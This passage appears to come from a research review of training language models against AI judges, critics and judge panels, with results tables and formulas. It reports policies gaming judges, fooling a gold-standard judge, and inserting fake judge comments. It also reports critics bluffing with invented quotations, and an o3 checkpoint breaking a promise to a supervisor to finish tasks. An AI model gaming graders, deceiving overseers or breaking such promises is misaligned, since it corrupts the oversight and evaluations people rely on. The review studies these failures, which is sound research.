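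The judge read the problem and the solution and had to reply yes or no. The reward depended on how much more probable the judge found "yes" than "no". GRPO then trained the policy for at least 150 steps, with no KL penalty. Wang counted a solution as accepted if it passed a cutoff, which was set for each combination so that 80% of the untrained policy's correct answers passed.

Wang logged how often the judge accepted answers to new questions in 11 of the 12 combinations, and the judge accepted more of them after training in all 11. Average accuracy on those questions always rose by less than 4 points or fell, and it fell a lot under the weaker judges. The table shows some of the results after 150 steps.

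| Policy | Source of reward | Answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | OLMo judge, 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| 0.5B | Qwen judge, 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 0.5B | Qwen judge, 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| 0.5B | Answer key | – | 33% → 32% |
| 1.5B | Qwen judge, 1.5B | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| 1.5B | Qwen judge, 3B | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| 1.5B | Qwen judge, 7B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
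| 1.5B | Answer key | – | 61% → 65% |

Larger judges from the same family were harder to fool, but even the 7B Qwen judge ended up accepting about half of all wrong training answers.

The answer-key rows serve the same purpose as Zhou's control. On a larger set of 500 questions, the 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points from training with the key, so an improvement was available that training with the judges did not produce. The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points, too little to distinguish from chance, so its flat accuracy under the 7B judge may be weak evidence about the judge. The fall to 2% is better evidence of a judge's effect, since training with the key caused no such fall.

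Someone who watched only the accuracy of the training answers could have missed all this, because it rose at first in 11 of the 12 combinations, in one case from 51% to 74%. Wang checked four of these combinations after 50 steps and found that the policy was mostly concentrating on answers it already considered most likely. Random samples became more accurate, but the policy's single most likely answer did not. Training with majority votes or with the answer key began the same way.

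Most of the mistakes that the judges accepted look ordinary. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The 1.5B policy correctly found 5, 8 and 28 but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge gave the answer 0.82 out of 1. Wang examined 220 accepted answers that the checking program had marked wrong. The first error was a wrong plan, such as a missing step, in 127 of them, an arithmetic slip in 54, and a misread quantity in 28. In all but one of the combinations, the wrong answers that fooled the judge were shorter than those that didn't, so the policies weren't succeeding by writing more. The weakest judges also accepted answers that were cut off at the length limit. One accepted 97% of the wrong answers of this kind.

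Wang's judges could not reason before replying, and the policies were tiny by current standards. Kenton and colleagues trained a much stronger policy, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class, which reasoned at length before writing a solution. For comparison with debate, they ran a version without a critic, in which the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged each solution. The problems resembled those of a difficult American mathematics competition. The judge could solve about 66% of them, and the policy initially solved slightly fewer.

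In this case, training on the judge's reward helped at first. Accuracy on new problems rose to 72.6%, compared with 77.3% for a policy trained on the answer key. Accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts agreed less and less with the truth. So a policy can learn to game the judge even when its reasoning isn't suppressed, although a policy with room to improve may do so before it starts gaming. A developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training, because the reward rises both before and after accuracy peaks.

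The gap between an agent's pass rate with the judge and its real success rate also varies between judges on tasks outside school mathematics. *SeekJudge* (2026) trained agents to operate computer applications for 75 steps, using a language-model judge's verdicts as the reward, while a rule-based program also checked every attempt. With a judge called CUAJudge, the judge's pass rate rose by 30.1 points and the real success rate by 5.1. With the SeekJudge system, the figures were 13.7 and 9.5, so most of the apparent progress was real. A third judge, OS-Themis, accepted fewer attempts than the rules did throughout, which means it rejected more successes than it accepted failures. Its pass rate rose by 7.9 points, about 5 of which were real.

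### Judges that reason before they score

Letting judges think before they score might help if their mistakes come from reacting to appearances. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* compares judges that reason with judges that reply at once, on general requests such as writing tasks. These have no answer key, so the researchers used a stronger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, as the "gold-standard" judge and treated its scores as correct.

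The judges were Qwen3 models trained to give answers the same scores, from 0 to 9, as gpt-oss-120b. The non-reasoning judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, learned to output the score directly. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion, also learned to imitate the reasoning that gpt-oss-120b had written before each score, and were then rewarded for coming close to its score. Each judge then supplied the reward for training three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. Finally, gpt-oss-120b scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new requests.

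Nearly all the policies ended up with close to the maximum score from the judge they trained on, but their scores from the gold-standard judge differed greatly. Agreement in the table measures how closely a judge matched gpt-oss-120b before the judge was used to train any policy, where 100 is a perfect match and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Judge used as the reward | Agreement | Policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b |
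|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low by the end |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a rubric for each request | 89.7 | Low by the end |
| 4B, reasoning learned by practice alone | 85.1 | Low by the end |
| 4B, reasoning imitated from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | High by the end |
| 8B, reasoning imitated from gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | High by the end |

Neither a larger non-reasoning judge nor a KL penalty stopped the gaming, though the larger judge delayed it. A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b, measured in advance, was a poor guide to whether policies would learn to game it. The 14B judge with a rubric agreed with gpt-oss-120b more than either 4B reasoning judge did, but policies still learned to game it. The judge's early accuracy was a similarly poor guide in Simonds and colleagues' Countdown experiments.

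The last two rows show high scores for policies trained with reasoning judges, but at least one policy earned them by misleading the gold-standard judge. The policies' gold-standard scores improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. The researchers inspected more than 100 answers from one of the policies, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. In all of them, the policy had stopped doing what users asked and instead wrote text that misled the judge about what a good answer would be and how good its own answer was. Rewriting the gold-standard judge's instructions to warn against this pattern did not solve the problem.

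The trick also worked on judges that weren't used in training. On Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed rival, the Llama policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3, which scored 92.4%. It scored 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, about level with o3 on both. The policies that started from Qwen models scored much lower, so the outcome also depends on the starting model.

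It is not clear why the imitated reasoning mattered so much. A judge that learns to reason like gpt-oss-120b may also learn its mistakes. A policy that fools this judge would then also fool gpt-oss-120b, while a policy trained on a different kind of judge would find tricks that gpt-oss-120b can detect. If so, the good scores in the last two rows reflect errors that the two judges share.

By reading the answers themselves, the researchers discovered that the agents had also fooled the gold-standard judge, which was meant to expose gaming. A stronger model can therefore provide a useful second opinion during training, but it does not replace a hidden check against ground truth. No such check exists for essays and advice, so having people read the answers regularly may be the closest substitute.

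### Models that act on what they think the grader wants

In all these experiments, training could have produced convincing answers even if the policy had no information about a judge. Some models, however, do take their grader into account. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

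This is hard to observe, because a model that serves its users and a model that serves its grader act alike whenever both want the same thing. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore set the two against each other. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and manuals, in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. A second copy read documents with the preferences swapped. If $f$ is the style in question, the measure is

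$$\text{rate of } f \text{ when the grader prefers it} \;-\; \text{rate of } f \text{ when the users prefer it}$$

A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. Naming an opponent in the documents matters because a helpful model might otherwise assume that users share the grader's taste.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) applied its method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of one training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader when it conflicted with users or with OpenAI's leadership. They changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The trend was strong on some tests and uncertain on others.

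In one test with higher stakes, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then can't finish its task without it. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership as wanting honesty, and 9% of the time when the roles were reversed. An early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint had broken the promise about as often as in the first case, so the main effect of the documents was to make it keep the promise more often when they described the grader as rewarding honesty.

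These documents describe an automated code grader, and the result comes from a single training run, so it applies to language-model judges only by analogy. It does suggest that a policy could also raise its reward by working out what its judge prefers. Such a reward-seeking policy could adapt to a new judge as soon as it learned that judge's preferences, whereas a policy that has only learned which mistakes one judge accepts may lose its advantage. The reward-seeking policy could also behave well on any test it recognised as one.

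## Does rewarding critics for finding faults prevent collapse and gaming?

A solver can learn to write mistakes that a judge accepts, but the judge might reject them if a critic were rewarded for pointing them out. Xue and colleagues argue that this is why CoMAS works. Their trained agents beat the untrained model on every benchmark, the rewards matched ground truth more closely as training went on, and the versions without critics or scorers did worse than the untrained model.

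### How much the CoMAS agents improved

The seven benchmarks cover mathematics (GSM8K and MATH-500), programming (HumanEval and MBPP), science (SciBench and GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU). Xue and colleagues evaluated the agents trained from the 3B model five times with different random seeds, and the table gives the mean and standard deviation when agents answer once. The last column comes from a single evaluation of agents trained from the 7B model.

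| Benchmark | Untrained 3B | CoMAS 3B | Gain, 3B | Gain, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.68 ± 0.35 | 84.68 ± 0.37 | +1.00 | +3.00 |
| MATH-500 | 51.52 ± 0.57 | 53.12 ± 0.10 | +1.60 | +2.20 |
| HumanEval | 69.76 ± 1.37 | 74.15 ± 2.06 | +4.39 | +0.61 |
| MBPP | 54.52 ± 0.45 | 56.32 ± 0.47 | +1.80 | +1.20 |
| SciBench | 32.30 ± 0.68 | 33.87 ± 0.13 | +1.57 | +1.20 |
| GPQA | 26.38 ± 1.05 | 29.06 ± 0.83 | +2.68 | +1.56 |
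| MMLU | 60.96 ± 0.39 | 62.12 ± 0.72 | +1.16 | +0.60 |

The 3B gains average 2.0 points here and 1.5 points in the single evaluation behind the main results. Most of the gains are larger than the spread, so they probably don't come from luck in sampling the answers, but they could still come from training, because all five evaluations used agents from the same training run.

The next table compares CoMAS with three other training methods in four set-ups. Each figure is the average change from the untrained model, in percentage points, in a single evaluation.

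| Training | Answering once | Most common of several answers | AutoGen | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoMAS, 3B | +1.50 | +2.02 | +9.84 | +1.75 |
| Self-rewarding, 3B | −0.11 | +0.81 | +3.35 | +0.26 |
| Majority votes, 3B | +0.84 | +1.26 | −5.98 | +1.22 |
| MAPoRL, 3B | +1.05 | +1.30 | +1.42 | +1.37 |
| CoMAS, 7B | +1.48 | +1.15 | +1.56 | +0.78 |

Training raises the 3B model's average score in the conversational AutoGen set-up by 9.8 points, from 33.5% to 43.3%. That is still about 11 points below the 54.2% that the untrained model scores when it answers alone. The untrained 7B model loses only 2 points in AutoGen, and training adds only 1.6. The 3B model's large gain therefore probably comes from learning to handle the conversation, not from much better reasoning.

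The design of the comparison with majority votes favours CoMAS, because Xue and colleagues gave the majority-vote agents dummy rewards on all the programming and science questions, which made up 1,400 of the 2,000. Even so, over five evaluations the majority-vote agents gained 3.8 points on MBPP, a programming benchmark, while the CoMAS agents gained 1.8. A gain on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the agents learned anything from the rewards for that subject.

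The MAPoRL result supports the same conclusion. MAPoRL trains agents in a debate, and Xue and colleagues replaced its usual reward model with a program that checks answers. The program's rewards should have been much more accurate than scores from a 3B model, yet MAPoRL gained less than CoMAS in all four set-ups. Differences of a point or so may depend more on the amount and kind of practice than on how accurate the reward is.

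### Did the rewards become more accurate?

The average reward does not indicate whether rewarding critics prevents collapse and gaming, because the split between solver and critic fixes it at 0.5. Comparing the scorer's judgments with ground truth is more useful. If a scorer accepted solutions at random, its precision would equal the agents' accuracy, so the difference between its precision and their accuracy shows how much better it is than random acceptance.

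| Training step | Accuracy | Precision | Difference | Recall | Correlation with truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.38% | 39.52% | 1.14 | 20.29% | 0.01 |
| 5 | 40.98% | 45.16% | 4.18 | 33.36% | 0.06 |
| 10 | 42.05% | 46.31% | 4.26 | 38.11% | 0.06 |
| 20 | 43.30% | 46.68% | 3.38 | 34.97% | 0.05 |
| 30 | 45.75% | 50.10% | 4.35 | 28.95% | 0.05 |

The last column is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which Kenton and colleagues use to track their judge. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. In terms of the accuracy $a$, the pass rate $P$ and the judge's true- and false-positive rates $T$ and $F$, it equals

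$$(T-F)\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{P(1-P)}}$$

Precision rose by 10.6 points, but accuracy rose by 7.4, so precision would have risen about 70% as much with a scorer that accepted answers at random. The correlation never exceeds 0.06.

These calculations assume that all the figures describe comparable answers, but Xue and colleagues say only that the accuracy comes from the validation set. They also do not say whether a score of 2 counts as acceptance. Reducing three scores to two verdicts loses information, so the full rewards may be somewhat better than they appear in the table. Still, the table gives little support to the claim that better rewards drove the agents' improvement.

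Kenton and colleagues show how to check whether both sides are learning when their average reward barely changes. They matched solvers from one point in training against critics from slightly earlier and slightly later. Later solvers won more often against a fixed critic until about 40% of the way through training, and later critics won more often against a fixed solver for roughly the first 25%. A similar test on saved CoMAS agents would be much more informative than the flat reward curves, although it would measure only skill at winning.

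### More agents, or more varied ones?

If critics help because they are separate agents, adding agents should improve the results. Xue and colleagues tested this with one, two and four copies of the 3B Qwen model, and paired one Qwen agent with one Llama agent. The changes are again averages over the seven benchmarks.

| Agents trained | Texts written in training | Answering once | Most common answer | AutoGen | Debate |
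|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Qwen | 48,000 | +0.10 | −0.19 | +7.90 | −0.16 |
| Two Qwen | 192,000 | +0.32 | +0.86 | +9.75 | +1.17 |
| Four Qwen | 768,000 | +1.50 | +2.02 | +9.84 | +1.75 |
| One Qwen, one Llama | Not reported | +2.21 | +2.78 | +6.64 | +2.13 |

Four agents do better than one in every set-up, but they also wrote 16 times as many texts and needed four times the memory. If the agents shared the texts equally, each of the four trained on 192,000 texts, four times as many as the single agent. Their discussions also lasted eight rounds instead of two. Xue and colleagues do not report a run in which a single agent had the same amount of practice in eight-round discussions, which would have separated the effect of peers from the effect of more training.

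The single agent also gained 7.9 points in AutoGen while writing, criticising and scoring its own solutions. Four agents gained only 1.9 points more, so most of the largest improvement reported for CoMAS required no peers.

The mixed pair beat four identical agents in three set-ups. In AutoGen, it scored about 3 points lower than two identical agents, so variety did not help everywhere, as Xue and colleagues suggest. But if copies of one model share blind spots, adding a second model family may help more than adding copies.

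*Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) also found a benefit from variety, but without using critics. It trained two models side by side, using each model's most common answer as the answer key for the other. Before training, exactly one of the two models was right on 29% to 31% of problems when they came from different families, and on 19% to 25% when they were copies. Across 12 training runs, pairs that still disagreed more at the end had larger gains over ordinary majority-vote training.

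Their theory shows why disagreement can help. Suppose two models give the correct answer to a question with probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, and treat all wrong answers as one. A model that trains on its own votes moves towards the correct answer only if its probability is above one half. Two models that train on each other's votes both reach the correct answer if

$$p_A + p_B > 1$$

With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the sum is above 1, and the stronger model leads the weaker one to the correct answer. Under the same condition, a partner can also do harm. A model with a probability of 0.6 would find the correct answer alone, but with a partner at 0.3 the sum is only 0.9, and both end up wrong.

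Yang, Bian and colleagues also compared their method with CoMAS, using the same training questions and benchmarks. Their method averaged 63.0% when the most common answer counted, and CoMAS averaged 58.9%. They copied the CoMAS scores from its publication instead of training it again. Their lead on MATH-500 is 12.8 points, about twice the largest gain that CoMAS made on any benchmark outside AutoGen, so it is worth checking that the two evaluations match. If the lead is real, varied models can learn more from comparing answers than identical models learn from criticising each other, at least where a program can match the answers.

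### Why a critic should help, and where the argument breaks

In *RLAC* (Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic, 2025), a critic names one probable fault in a solver's text, such as a false claim in a biography or a test that a program will fail. A reliable external validator then checks whether the fault is real. If it is, the critic earns 1 and the solver earns 0; otherwise, the rewards are reversed.

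Let $R(y,c)$ be 1 if solution $y$ survives objection $c$ and 0 if the objection identifies a real fault. A solution is faultless only if it survives every possible objection:

$$\min_c R(y,c) = 1$$

There may be far too many objections for the validator to check them all. A good critic picks the one most likely to succeed, so the validator needs to check only that one.

CoMAS has the same split of rewards but no validator. The scorer's opinion, $J(y,c)$, takes the place of $R(y,c)$, so a critic that gets better at earning reward moves towards

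$$\min_c J(y,c)$$

which is the objection that the scorer finds most convincing, true or not. If the scorer would believe even one false objection to a correct solution, a skilled enough critic will find it, so training can make the critic more harmful as it makes it more persuasive.

The results of *RLAC* suggest that rewarding critics for finding faults works well when the check is sound. The paper trained Qwen3-8B to write eight-sentence biographies and used a tool called FactScore to check claims against Wikipedia.

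| Training method | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography | Share correct | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
| Reward model, no checks | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | – |
| Checking every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| Trained critic, with checks | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

The solver stated more correct facts after training than before, so it did not avoid mistakes simply by writing less. However, FactScore supplied both the reward and the final measurement, so these figures can't show whether the solver learned to exploit FactScore's errors.

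The validator also removes the critic's incentive to invent faults. The critic proposes several faults in each text and learns from pairs in which the validator confirmed one fault and rejected another. If a biography contains no faults, there is no pair, so the critic learns nothing from it.

### Training a critic against a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues tested the harder case, in which a weaker language model decides who wins and no program checks its verdict. They trained one policy to act as both solver and critic. Its accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for many more steps, while the solver trained without a critic peaked at 72.6% and then declined. Training with the critic closed about 45% of the gap between that solver and one trained on the answer key.

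Without a critic, the solver also learned to insert comments into its solutions in which it pretended to be the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60% nearly all did. The judge's assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver did not learn to insert these comments, although it still skipped steps and occasionally called a problem flawed.

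This is the best evidence here that a trained critic can prevent a solver from gaming a judge. But it is hard to tell how much of the delay came from the critic, because the solver's training also changed. For debate, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training with two players stable, and used only half of each batch to train the solver to write solutions. Smaller updates would also slow down gaming. A run without a critic at the lower learning rate would help show how much the critic contributed.

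The critic learned to game the judge to some extent. It conceded often at first but rarely by the end. It pointed out some real gaps in the reasoning but also raised quibbles, such as whether a problem involved real or complex numbers. The quibbles seldom won a majority of the judge's votes.

The critic behaved much worse with a less capable judge. Kenton and colleagues prevented the judge from reasoning before it answered and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words. The critic then relied mainly on bluffs, which the judge often believed. The critic invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and put its claims in bold or capitals.

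When the solver could reply, the weak judge focused on the mathematical details again, and the solver became nearly as accurate as it had been with the ordinary judge. But the solver also began writing in capitals and accusing the critic. With the ordinary judge, a reply made no difference.

A solver can still learn to give correct answers when its critic is dishonest. In one test, Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers and the critic to lead the weakened judge to the wrong verdict. The solver soon ignored its instruction because correct answers won more easily, and it became about as accurate as in a normal debate, although the critic kept inventing errors. They also describe a concurrent experiment on easier mathematics in which the solver improved while the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections. As long as correct solutions are harder to attack on average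 than wrong ones, they still earn more reward, even if many verdicts are wrong.

### Does the critic need training?

A critic might help only because it gives the judge a second view. Training it would then add cost and an incentive to bluff, with no benefit. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, examined this in 2026 without training any model. For each question, it had a model write 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker judge estimated the chance that the solution was right. Choosing the solution with the highest estimate imitates a solver that has learned to win, and choosing the critique that lowers the estimate most does the same for a critic.

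In the main test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 debated 28 programming problems, formal proofs and abstract puzzles before a Qwen judge. Without critiques, stronger selection of solutions made the chosen programs less accurate, though the judge rated them higher. Ordinary critiques reversed the drop in accuracy. Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one made no measurable difference to accuracy. Extra thinking by the solver did not explain the benefit of debate on programs and puzzles, but on formal proofs it helped more than debate did.

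Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in preliminary runs, where critics that did not learn gave results similar to or worse than having no critic. This could be because thousands of updates can produce tricks that the original model would almost never write, which selecting among existing answers can't do, and because a solver in training can adapt to a critic that never changes. Arcadia Alignment also warns that its small sample could have hidden a modest benefit. So how much a critic gains from training is uncertain and may depend on how long the solver trains against it.

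### When a judge can use a critique

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined when a critic improves a judge's verdicts. It tested five combinations of models and tasks, using programming problems and abstract puzzles, without training the models. Debate raised the judge's macro-F1, a score that weights recognising right and wrong answers equally, by 7 to 16 points in three combinations and made no difference in the other two.

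Debate helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's view as a claim to check. If the judge merely summarised what the critic said, the critic's knowledge was of little use. The judge's own skill at the task did not predict whether debate would help.

The first condition is a problem for CoMAS. Its critics and scorers start as copies of one model, so a critic has no obvious advantage over the scorer apart from its different instructions. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the critic soon became more capable than the judge. The condition may also help explain why pairing Qwen with Llama worked better than adding more copies of Qwen. Each model probably recognises some mistakes that the other misses.

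Even a critic that knows more than the judge can be slow to learn how to guide the judge to the right verdict. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with the answer key while keeping the solver frozen. The critic learned to decide whether a solution was right fairly well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change.

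Other studies of debate give mixed results. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training debaters made judges more accurate, after an earlier attempt had found no significant improvement. The debaters argued over two possible answers to reading questions, and each had an even chance of being assigned the wrong one. This experiment can show that judges choose better, but not that solvers learn to write better answers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports different results for human and AI judges. Its debaters also defend opposing statements and may not concede, so they cannot honestly agree.

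Even rewards that draw on ground truth can fail in a more elaborate debate. Guan and Hou (*When Debate Fails*, 2026) trained two copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about long passages. A prover splits its claim into smaller claims, an estimator gives the probability that each is true, and the prover chooses which one to examine next. At the end, a much stronger model checks a simple claim. In theory, the prover gains nothing from hiding a mistake if the estimator's probabilities are accurate.

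In practice, the agents exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative behaviour. Guan and Hou conclude that gradient-based training may not produce honesty even when the incentive favours it in theory, and that the small model is not the only cause. The second claim is hard to establish with a model this small, which sometimes failed even to write a valid probability. The first also applies to CoMAS, since an argument about which strategies are best does not show that training will find them.

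### Paying critics for something other than persuasion

Several systems reward a critic for correctness or usefulness instead of for winning. *MADA-RL* (2026) gives its critic the solvers' answers and asks it for an answer of its own, then compares the result with the answer key. If $R$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $m$ is the share of solvers who were right, the accuracy part of the critic's advantage is

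$$2(R - m)$$

If only a quarter of the solvers were right, a correct critic gets +1.5 and a wrong one gets −0.5. If three quarters were right, a correct critic gets +0.5 and a wrong one gets −1.5. The critic therefore gains most by being right when most solvers are wrong, and it gains nothing from being persuasive. This method requires a known answer for every training question.

Another approach is to reward a critic only if its suggestions improve its partner's next response. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that learn together, describes a system called WaltzRL that does this. A critic that invents faults should then earn little. But something must still judge whether the new response is better, and if a language model does so, the critic and its partner can learn together to raise its scores without improving the responses.

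*Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) avoids this by rewarding the critic according to the outcome of the task. The critic advises a frozen model while that model works. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several linked facts, a critic trained from Qwen3-4B raised Qwen3-4B's own success rate by 25 points. It also helped larger models that it had not trained with. On self-contained tasks that a model can solve in one pass, however, the critic can learn to write out the whole solution for the other model to copy. This raises the reward and may well produce the right answer, but the critic is no longer criticising the other model's work.

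## Do panels, stronger judges or judges that answer first stop the gaming?

A critic also needs training and can learn to mislead. Using a better judge, or several judges, would be simpler. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* tests both ideas on answers to school mathematics problems from Qwen3-4B, the model Zhou trained on its own verdicts.

### Larger judges and other model families

Zhou gave the answers to judges that were not used in training. The table shows what they accepted in one of the three runs. The panel in the last row accepts an answer only if the Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma judges all accept it.

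| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before training | Wrong answers accepted, after training | Correct answers accepted, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the solver itself) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 96.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 93.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 65.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 96.9% |
| Unanimous panel of three | 43.8% | 55.2% | 63.8% |

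The 14B judge is 3.5 times the solver's size, yet it accepted 77% of the wrong answers after training. The Llama judge accepted fewer of them, but it also rejected more than a third of the correct answers. After training, it accepted correct answers only 8 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 16.5 points for the 14B judge.

A judge's strictness can also depend on the wording of its prompt. When Zhou had the same Llama model judge programs under strict instructions, it accepted none of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones. Under more balanced instructions, it accepted 92% of the wrong ones and 97% of the correct ones. A low acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence that a judge can tell correct solutions from wrong ones.

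A judge from another family does seem to help with answers that nobody has trained to fool it. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, which ranged from Sudoku to graduate-level science. They measured a judge's usefulness by its verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. With $a$ for the solver's accuracy, and $T$ and $F$ for the judge's true- and false-positive rates, this is

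$$\text{gain} = \frac{aT}{aT + (1-a)F} - a$$

Gains from judging were smallest when a model judged its own answers, somewhat larger when it judged answers from other models in its family, and largest when it judged answers from other families. The more a judge's own solutions resembled the solver's, the more wrong answers it accepted. Training models to reason made them worse at judging their own answers but better at judging those from other families. Judges helped more with mathematics and logic puzzles than with questions of fact, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

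Part of this pattern may come from how the gain is measured. The gain can't exceed $1-a$, so a strong model that makes few mistakes can gain little from judging its own solutions, while the average across families includes weaker solvers with more mistakes to catch. The false-positive rates show the same pattern, but that may also be partly because a strong model's few mistakes are hard for any judge to spot.

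Lu and colleagues also did not train any solver against their judges, and such training removes most of the benefit. Their formula, applied to Zhou's figures, gives the 14B judge a gain of about 10 points before training and 3 after, and the Llama judge a gain of 8 before and 2 after.

### Why the errors of a panel do not multiply

If three judges made unrelated errors, a panel that required all three to agree would be much harder to fool than any one of them. The chance that all three accept a wrong answer would be the product of their separate rates, 0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918, or about 47%. The real panel accepted 55% of wrong answers, or 581 compared with the expected 497 or so. That was the lowest rate of the three runs, which averaged 65%.

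The panel was hardly stricter than the Llama judge alone. It accepted 581 wrong answers and about 170 correct ones, so only 23% of the answers it approved were right, compared with 20% without any judge.

An invented example shows why the rates don't multiply. Suppose a solver's wrong answers look either tidy or clumsy. Each of three judges accepts 90% of the tidy ones and 10% of the clumsy ones, and no judge knows what the others decide. If half of the wrong answers look tidy, each judge accepts 50% of them overall. The panel accepts

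$$0.5 \times 0.9^3 + 0.5 \times 0.1^3 = 0.365$$

or 36.5%, almost three times the 12.5% that multiplying 50% by itself three times would suggest. Now suppose training raises the share of tidy mistakes to 90%.

| | Tidy share of wrong answers | Each judge accepts | Product of the three rates | Panel accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 36.5% |
| After training | 90% | 82% | 55.1% | 65.6% |

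The judges have not become more lenient. They all respond to tidiness, and the solver now supplies more of it. More generally, let $u$ measure how plausible a wrong answer looks, and let $q_i(u)$ be the chance that judge $i$ accepts it. If the chance rises with $u$ for every judge, and the judges otherwise decide independently, then

$$E[q_1(u)\,q_2(u)\,q_3(u)] \;\ge\; E[q_1(u)]\,E[q_2(u)]\,E[q_3(u)]$$

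The left side is the panel's false-positive rate, and the right side is the product of the judges' separate rates. A different voting rule doesn't solve the problem, because any rule that approves an answer when every judge approves it would have let through all 581 mistakes. A majority vote accepts everything that a unanimous panel accepts, and more.

A panel can still help with answers that nobody has optimised. On programs written by an untrained Qwen3-1.7B, Zhou's strictest judge accepted 26% of the wrong ones, and a panel of three that had to agree unanimously accepted 16%. Even on these programs, all three judges accepted the same wrong program 2.4 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

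Zhou then trained the mathematics solver on the unanimous verdict of the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges. Averaged over three runs, the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy stayed the same. The share accepted by the Qwen3-14B judge, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%. That is more than the 77% that Qwen3-14B accepted from the solver trained on Qwen3-14B's own verdicts, although the two tests used different numbers of questions. A solver that has to satisfy three judges at once may learn what persuades judges in general.

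### How many independent votes a panel holds

The size of the problem can be estimated from how closely judges' errors go together. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula from survey statistics. If $k$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\phi$, they carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

independent judges. Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families, and their task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were worth 9/4.13, or about 2.2 votes. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or 2.6.

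All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been unrelated, we would expect fewer than one such item. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. In two similar tests, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, or with a standard statistical method for combining raters, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

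The right answer in these tests was the one most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of the errors the judges shared may be defensible readings. But nine judges were also worth only about two independent votes on RewardBench, a benchmark in which the judge picks the better of two answers.

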